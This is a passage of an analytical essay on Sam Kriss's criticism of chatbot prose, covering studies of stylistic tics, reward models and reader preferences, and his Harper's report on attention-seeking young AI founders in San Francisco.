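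*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that "overfitting" is the right word. In its experiments, the models that best predicted post-training text had the least varied output. The researchers measured prediction on text held out from training, where an overfitted model would do badly. So a model can become monotonous by learning its post-training text well, without overfitting.

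Rewarding well-rated answers explains more, as a study of the Mandarin "not X, but Y" construction shows. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) found it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often in the answers of five commercial models as in human writing. Of 307 uses they examined in context, 52.8% were correct but unnecessary. They then rewrote the sentences and ran both versions through five reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Three of the five scored the original higher than "Y, not X" in roughly 70% or more of the unnecessary cases, excluding ties.

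In a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title, a chatbot wrote that he was champion not because he had finally won, but because two decades of effort had earned him redemption. He was in fact champion because he won the final. An AI judge called the chatbot's sentence "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it because it "reads smoothly and passionately". The sentence resembles the tickling script, except that it imitates the sound of eloquence instead of laughter.

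The judges don't always share the public's taste. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time in tests built around superficial features such as length and jargon. Preference training also doesn't always produce the same tics. Peng and colleagues found that "not X, but Y" became more frequent in the Chinese output of an open model called Tülu 3 at each stage of its training. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, looked for "rather than" in research papers written in English by a version of the same model, and found no increase. The choice of data evidently matters. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that one training method narrows a model's output to different degrees depending on the data, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode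 Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on examples can restore variety.

### Virginia Woolf's plateful of water

Kriss also argues that chatbots attach sensory language to abstractions because they have no senses, and this explanation drew most of the replies. His evidence is a story in which Thursday is a "liminal day that tastes of almost-Friday". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had presented the story as proof of a new model's talent. Kriss admires a line in Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*, "The great plateful of blue water was before her", and says that AI could never have written it. No AI has looked out over a huge view or sat down hungry in front of a heap of food, he says, so none can understand how the two experiences are alike.

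The journalist Max Read liked the essay but doubted this part. In *Will A.I. writing ever be good?*, published in Read Max, he argues that such phrases are an easy way to impress people who are skimming, and that companies tune chatbots to impress those readers. He also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks the market for ambitious prose is too small for any company to sacrifice performance in maths and coding for it. Read compares the result to the glib, fluent copy that once filled the front pages of magazines. His explanation of the crowd-pleasing fits the reward-model experiments well and doesn't depend on what a machine can feel.

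Henry Oliver, who writes the newsletter The Common Reader, objected to the word "never". In *Is it unliterary to oppose AI?* he agrees that AI is currently bad at literary writing, but says that nobody yet knows what it will become. He writes that people may oppose finding out, as long as they acknowledge that this is a rather unliterary attitude. That criticism doesn't fit Kriss very well, since he spent months trying to write a novel with GPT. But Oliver is right about "never", because Kriss treats understanding an experience and writing well about it as the same thing. Helen Keller, blind and deaf from infancy, wrote about colours she knew only from other people's words. Unlike ChatGPT, she had felt hunger, but her example shows that language alone can enable a writer to describe some things they haven't sensed.

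An experiment that The New Yorker discussed in *What if Readers Like A.I.-Generated Fiction?* further challenges Kriss's claim. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked three chatbots and writers with graduate training for passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For 30 of the authors, they also trained ChatGPT on each author's complete works. Then 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

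The table gives the odds ratios, with the approximate share of choices that went to the AI passage in brackets. A ratio above 1 favours AI. The ratios look more dramatic than the shares because they divide the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human one, which counts the same preference twice.

| Readers and question | Prompted chatbots | ChatGPT trained on the author |
|---|---|---|
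| Trained writers, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The trained writers shared Kriss's dislike of ordinary chatbot prose, while the general readers slightly preferred it. Both groups' judgments shifted in AI's favour once ChatGPT had been trained on the author's work. A program for detecting AI text flagged 97% of the passages produced by prompting alone and 3% of those produced after the extra training. Kriss had written that AIs "can't really write any other way", but the training removed most of the clichés, even though ChatGPT still could not see or feel hunger. The training cost a median of $81 per author, which suggests that the obstacle Lambert describes is lack of interest more than cost.

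The result has limits. A short imitation of a living style is much easier to write than a novel, the trained writers' preference on quality was modest, and the general readers hardly agreed with one another. None of the passages had to contain an image as new as Woolf's.

### Claude's letter to Tuesday

In March 2026 Kriss said that he had seen no improvement in AI writing. His example was an open letter to Tuesday written by Claude, which he found humourless. He conceded that he was mostly seeing the work of weaker models, and that AI often goes on to do what critics say it cannot, as had already happened with his own example of the tickling Simpsons.

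Kriss conceded more than he needed to about the tics, since two studies give no reason to think that a stronger model would have avoided them. Zamaraeva and colleagues had several GPT models write papers from the titles and abstracts of 200 articles published in 2019. "Rather than" appeared 0.11 times per thousand words in the original articles, 0.08 times in the papers by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 1.98 times in those by the much newer GPT-6-sol. Small and large Claude models all used it at similar rates. A small study by Boggia (2026), *Artificial Epanorthosis*, found that in speeches the two larger Claude models used "not X, but Y" and related figures two to three times as often as human orators, while the smallest matched them. In informal answers, the same models used these figures less than people do. Boggia calls both results only suggestive.

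Counting phrases can't establish whether writing is funny or has literary quality. The reader experiment comes closer. It used GPT-4o, which was already more than a year old when Kriss's essay appeared, so a way to remove much of what he disliked existed before he complained about it. However, the chatbots most people use still had these habits in the autumn of 2026.

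## His report on young AI founders in San Francisco

In September 2025 Kriss visited San Francisco to meet young people who were doing well out of the AI boom. Harper's published his report, *Child's Play*, online the following February and in its March issue, with the subtitle "Tech's new generation and the end of thinking". Apart from a digression on the rationalists, it is mostly about three people. Roy Lee runs a company called Cluely. Eric Zhu was managing a venture-capital fund while still at school. Donald Boat is an online personality who goaded Sam Altman into buying him a gaming computer.

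Kriss liked San Francisco's trees but disliked its advertising. In passages carried by frontpage from a discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, he describes advertisements on every corner written in "aggressively alien nonsense", as if every visitor wanted some arcane business service for their startup. Several readers recognised the description. One said that the city's billboards had baffled outsiders since at least the early 1990s. Another had got used to seeing advertisements for fighter-jet engines on the Washington metro.

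### Lee, Zhu and Boat

Lee became known for Interview Coder, a program that gave software engineers AI-written answers during job interviews. Columbia University suspended him over it in March 2025. By late April he had raised $5.3 million for Cluely, which promised to help people cheat on "literally everything" (Morris, 2025, *Columbia student, who was suspended over his AI job interview cheating tool*). In the launch video, Lee bumbles through a date while a large display shows him the woman's interests and suggests what to say. He told 404 Media, in *The Man Who Wants AI to Help You Cheat on Everything*, that the tool would feel like cheating at first, but that "if we win, nobody will think this is cheating". He may be right that attitudes change, as they did with pocket calculators, but calculators didn't have to be hidden to work, while Cluely's selling point was that the person on the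 other end of the call couldn't tell it was being used.

Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Ideas Mocked Over Penchant for Favoring Young Entrepreneurs with 'Agency'* quotes Kriss as saying that Lee's "grand contribution to the world" was a program that told people what to do. By that description, Cluely is a commercial product similar to the earring in Alexander's story, though the earring gave good advice. TWiST Ticker's *Hayden AI sues its own co-founder* reports that, by most accounts, Cluely worked as intended only occasionally.

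Most of Zhu's story comes from Zhu himself. His clients wanted to talk during school hours, so he took their calls in the school bathroom. He bought hall passes from drug dealers and told his counsellor that he had prostate trouble. Soon he was discussing tech regulation with a US senator over Zoom, and then he set up a $20 million fund. Police looking for dealers once raided the bathroom while he was talking to an investor. The school eventually threw him out, and he moved to San Francisco. When Kriss asked why he had started a fund and his classmates hadn't, Zhu said that he had been really bored, and that anyone could do it.

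Zhu had recently turned eighteen when the essay appeared. His company, Sperm Racing, stages races between sperm, and Kriss called it "first and foremost a social media hype machine". The company's other products include plastic-free boxer briefs and a gummy supplement called Sperm Worms, according to an August 2026 Paris Review article about its World Cup.

Boat has no company. After he badgered Altman into paying for the computer, other people in tech began sending him things too. Kriss thought they did it only because Altman had and they didn't want to miss a trend. Startups then contacted Boat, hoping to use his fame, and one offered to fly him to the French Riviera. Boat told Kriss that he thinks video games are a waste of time and doesn't use the computer. He said his benefactors have "too much money and nothing going on".

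Kriss puts the three in one story because each got money or goods largely by being noticed. He calls Boat's stunt "a brutally simplified miniature of the entire VC economy". In venture capital (VC), investors buy shares in young companies, and a well-known investor's decision to back a startup often persuades others to invest. The comparison is incomplete, because Boat's donors got no shares and could hope only for publicity, while a venture fund has to answer for its losses. Zhu fits less well than the other two because, if his account is true, he had done more than post online, having found clients and raised a fund before he became a spectacle.

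### From cheap code to agency

Kriss's main argument begins with programmers, whom tech companies paid well because there weren't enough of them. Now people can make software by telling an AI in ordinary language what they want, which is called vibe coding. Kriss says that even at Google, AI writes a quarter of the code, and that the highly paid workers in San Francisco's cafés are generally copying and pasting from a ChatGPT window. The Google figure was already old. Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, gave it in October 2024, and he was talking about new code that engineers then reviewed. In a café, an observer can seldom tell from a glance at a stranger's screen whether the pasted text is a program or an email.

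Interview Coder is better evidence for this step than anything Kriss saw over people's shoulders. Employers such as Amazon and Meta set programming puzzles because solving one used to indicate skill, but a candidate with Lee's program could solve them without any. The puzzles therefore no longer tested skill, though the job may still have required it.

Kriss then extends the point from coding to thinking in general. He writes that the industry liked to see itself as a meritocracy that rewarded intelligence and expertise, "but all that barely matters anymore". Once there is superhuman AI, the difference between a brilliant programmer and an "ordinary six-pack-drinking bozo" will mean about as much as the difference between two ants. He presents this emphatically as one of Silicon Valley's new doctrines, and it is hard to tell how much of it he accepts. It is also a forecast, like those in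 AI 2027, so his reporting from San Francisco in 2025 could not have confirmed it.

According to the same doctrine, humans still have one advantage, agency, which means being ready to act without waiting for permission or consensus. In a sarcastic account quoted on the blog hsu.cy, Kriss writes that highly agentic people "drive like bulldozers through whatever's in their way", and that AIs can't compete because they lack the unpleasant childhood experiences that make a person so hungry. He says that interviewers at tech companies commonly ask candidates whether they are "mimetic" (inclined to copy others) or "agentic", and that nobody should answer "mimetic". After meeting some agentic people, he decided that agency had less to do with doing things than with "constantly chasing attention online".

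Kriss calls Cluely and Lee "intensely, and intentionally, controversial", a line that Techmeme's *Interviews with Cluely's Roy Lee, Donald Boat* picked out. The description is fair, and material from Cluely's own investor strongly supports it. In June 2025 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz published *Building Cluely*, a conversation between Lee and two of its partners. Kim, Torenberg and Lee (2025) ask what would happen if virality were "the entire product", and promise to explain why it is Cluely's moat, or protection from competitors. They praise the company for its short videos and "polarizing product drops". Kriss also told Will Stephenson, who interviewed him for Harper's, that these founders court controversy on purpose.

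Cluely is not the only such company. *The New Meta for Silicon Valley Startups Is Nihilism* (Dellinger, 2026) describes Doublespeed, which raised $1 million from the same firm. It runs AI agents that look like ordinary social media accounts until a brand pays to turn them into influencers. Its 21-year-old chief executive, Zuhair Lakhani, boasted in the launch video that he would kill the internet as people know it. He later told New York Magazine that he had no problem "leaning into the dystopian feeling of our company", because it had brought the attention. Lakhani would have fitted easily into *Child's Play*, but his product poses a problem for the doctrine of agency. If software can chase attention for anyone who pays, people who are merely good at chasing attention have no lasting advantage over it.

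The last part of the argument is fear. Kriss reports a belief that humanity is in the early stages of a "bifurcation event", in which a few people will become rich and powerful beyond imagination and many others will become useless and sink into a permanent underclass, as helpless as the people now muttering on San Francisco's streets. Someone who believes this has good reason to hurry and little reason to spend ten years mastering a subject. Cluely appealed directly to the belief by advertising that the future would reward leverage, not effort, which suggests that the fear was common enough to use in marketing. But the fear doesn't explain much about Zhu, who said he was bored, or Boat, who thinks the whole scene is ridiculous. Of the three, only Lee's business has an obvious connection with the underclass.

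### What cheap code has changed

The claim about coding is the easiest part of the argument to check. In a study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose that writing code is a share *c* of the work behind a release, and that AI makes this part *s* times as fast while the rest takes as long as before. Output then rises by a factor of

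1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*)

A rise of 180% makes *s* 2.8, and a 30% rise in releases makes the whole expression 1.3. *c* is then about 0.36, so writing code would be a little over a third of the work. Even if writing code took no time, releases would rise by only about 56%. These numbers are an illustration, because 180% was the top of the range and a programmer who produces more code hasn't necessarily done the same job faster.

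The remaining work includes deciding what to build, checking that it works, and fixing it when it doesn't. Much of that takes the expertise that supposedly barely matters anymore. The download figures support Kriss more. If there is more software but downloads don't rise to match, each new program has to compete harder to be noticed. That makes a founder who is good at getting noticed more valuable, and an investor could see this without any theory about superhuman AI.

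Attempts to let amateurs write programs are also much older than chatbots. In the London Review of Books, Paul Taylor recalls tinkering in the 1970s with a *Star Trek* game written in BASIC, a language designed to make programming easy for non-specialists. Programming nevertheless became a large and well-paid profession. Taylor thinks that this time the jobs are already disappearing. But StrictlyVC's *Anthropic to Pentagon See You in Court* reports that, by the trading firm Citadel Securities' count, advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in the year to March 2026, partly because companies were spending so much on AI. Advertisements don't always lead to hires, and the rise could follow a much larger fall, but it would still be surprising if the industry no longer needed programmers.

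### The edge of the industry

Kriss told Stephenson that the founders he had met are at the edge of the AI industry and don't train AI themselves. Lee and Lakhani sell products that run on models, Zhu sells underwear, and Boat sells nothing. This concession is important because he draws conclusions in the essay about what Silicon Valley as a whole now rewards. The people who build the models work at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Kriss's evidence about them is mostly secondhand, through Alexander.

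Another problem is that the people a visiting writer can find most easily are those who devote themselves to getting attention, and they have time for a journalist from Harper's. A founder who spends the day phoning hospital purchasing departments is much harder to write about. On Hacker News, a reader called mjr00 said that someone in their early twenties trying to raise nine figures for an AI startup does need to project an image like Lee's, but thought that most other people need only a small network who know their skills.

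The issue of the newsletter StrictlyVC that carried the Citadel figure lists 27 startups that had just raised money. They include a maker of plasma reactors for fertiliser, a company that detects weeds with cameras and pulls them up mechanically, and a care platform for old people's homes. The four in San Francisco work on cybersecurity, customer research for private equity firms, cargo aircraft and software agents for office workers. Andreessen Horowitz led two of the 27 investments, in the cybersecurity firm and in a company that automates purchasing. The one-line descriptions don't cover how the founders behave online, but they show that Andreessen Horowitz, which paid for virality, also funds the kind of arcane business service that puzzled Kriss on his arrival.

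A few conspicuous companies can still affect the others. When Fortune (2025) asked investors in September about the pressure on startups to grow quickly, two brought up Cluely. The company had falsely claimed that its annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) had doubled to $7 million in a week. Fortune's other examples were firms such as Cursor, an AI coding tool that went from nothing to $100 million in a year. Investors were therefore measuring ordinary startups against Cluely's numbers as well as Cursor's.

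One Hacker News reader complained that Kriss never explains why investors keep giving money to people who openly advertise themselves as con artists. Another reader, FloorEgg, answered that most venture capitalists can't tell which young companies are good, so they ask whether the founder can generate enough excitement to sell the next round of shares at a higher price. Suppose a fund pays $5 million for a tenth of a company, valuing it at $50 million. If the next investor accepts a valuation of $150 million, the fund can tell its own backers that its stake is worth nearly $15 million, even if the product hasn't improved. FloorEgg gave no evidence that funds reason this way, but the theory explains the investments without assuming, as Kriss does, that investors have come to value agency for its own sake.

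### Cluely and the press

In March 2026, weeks after the essay appeared, Lee admitted on X that the $7 million figure was a lie. He called it the only "blatantly dishonest" thing he had said publicly online. He also said that "some woman" had cold-called him to ask about numbers, and that he hadn't expected an article. TechCrunch reporter Julie Bort showed that this account was also untrue. Cluely's publicist had emailed TechCrunch in June 2025 to offer an interview, passed on Lee's number and confirmed that he was expecting the call.

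Lee put the real figure at about $5.2 million. A sceptic on X had calculated that, at $20 a month, the original claim required more than 29,000 paying customers. The corrected figure would require about 21,700. If Lee's second figure is more reliable than his first, the stunts did bring in customers, and the number is still remarkable for a company only a few months old. He also says Cluely has become profitable.

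The episode affects how far readers should trust *Child's Play*. Readers who know about Kriss's invented theologians may wonder what he made up, as The Algorithmic Bridge did. They have at least as much reason to wonder what his subjects made up, since these people make their living by telling good stories about themselves to anyone with an audience. Zhu would have reason to tell a journalist about the police raid whether or not it happened. The episode also helps explain why such people welcome a hostile writer. Being mocked in Harper's still brings them attention, and Lakhani has said that a dystopian reputation is good for business.

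Cluely has since stopped promising to help people cheat. It now sells a conventional AI assistant that takes notes in meetings, and has its headquarters in New York. The change fits TechCrunch's judgement, after Lee spoke at its Disrupt conference, that social media attention goes only so far without a product strong enough to keep customers. It fits less well with Kriss's placing of Lee in "a new and possibly permanent overclass", because Lee now has to compete with every other company that makes a note-taker.

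### The loss of specialised knowledge

Kriss writes that it "did not seem like a good idea" for some of the world's richest people to reward agency instead of any particular skill. His conclusion doesn't depend on whether Lee succeeds. In the interview with Stephenson, he went further and said that a world that loses its specialised knowledge risks a dark age.

Hacker News readers argued about a similar fear. One, voxleone, wrote that civilisation depends on people who run power grids and write compilers (programs that turn code into machine instructions), and that it can survive hype but not "a steady erosion of mastery". Another, hdtx54, replied that no far-sighted masters had planned the power grid, and that its builders learned from exploding boilers and wiring that burned down towns. Both could be right, because somebody has to remember the lessons of such failures. In the 2000s, for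 example, American engineers had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a secret material in some nuclear warheads. Production had stopped, most of the people who understood it had gone, and their predecessors had kept few records.

A dark age would need that to happen in many fields at once, and young people would have to stop entering those fields. A handful of famous founders isn't enough to show that young people have stopped. Entry-level hiring would be better evidence, since a company that gives its beginners' work to AI may have no experts in fifteen years. Citadel's 11% doesn't settle the matter, because it combines advertisements for beginners and experienced engineers.
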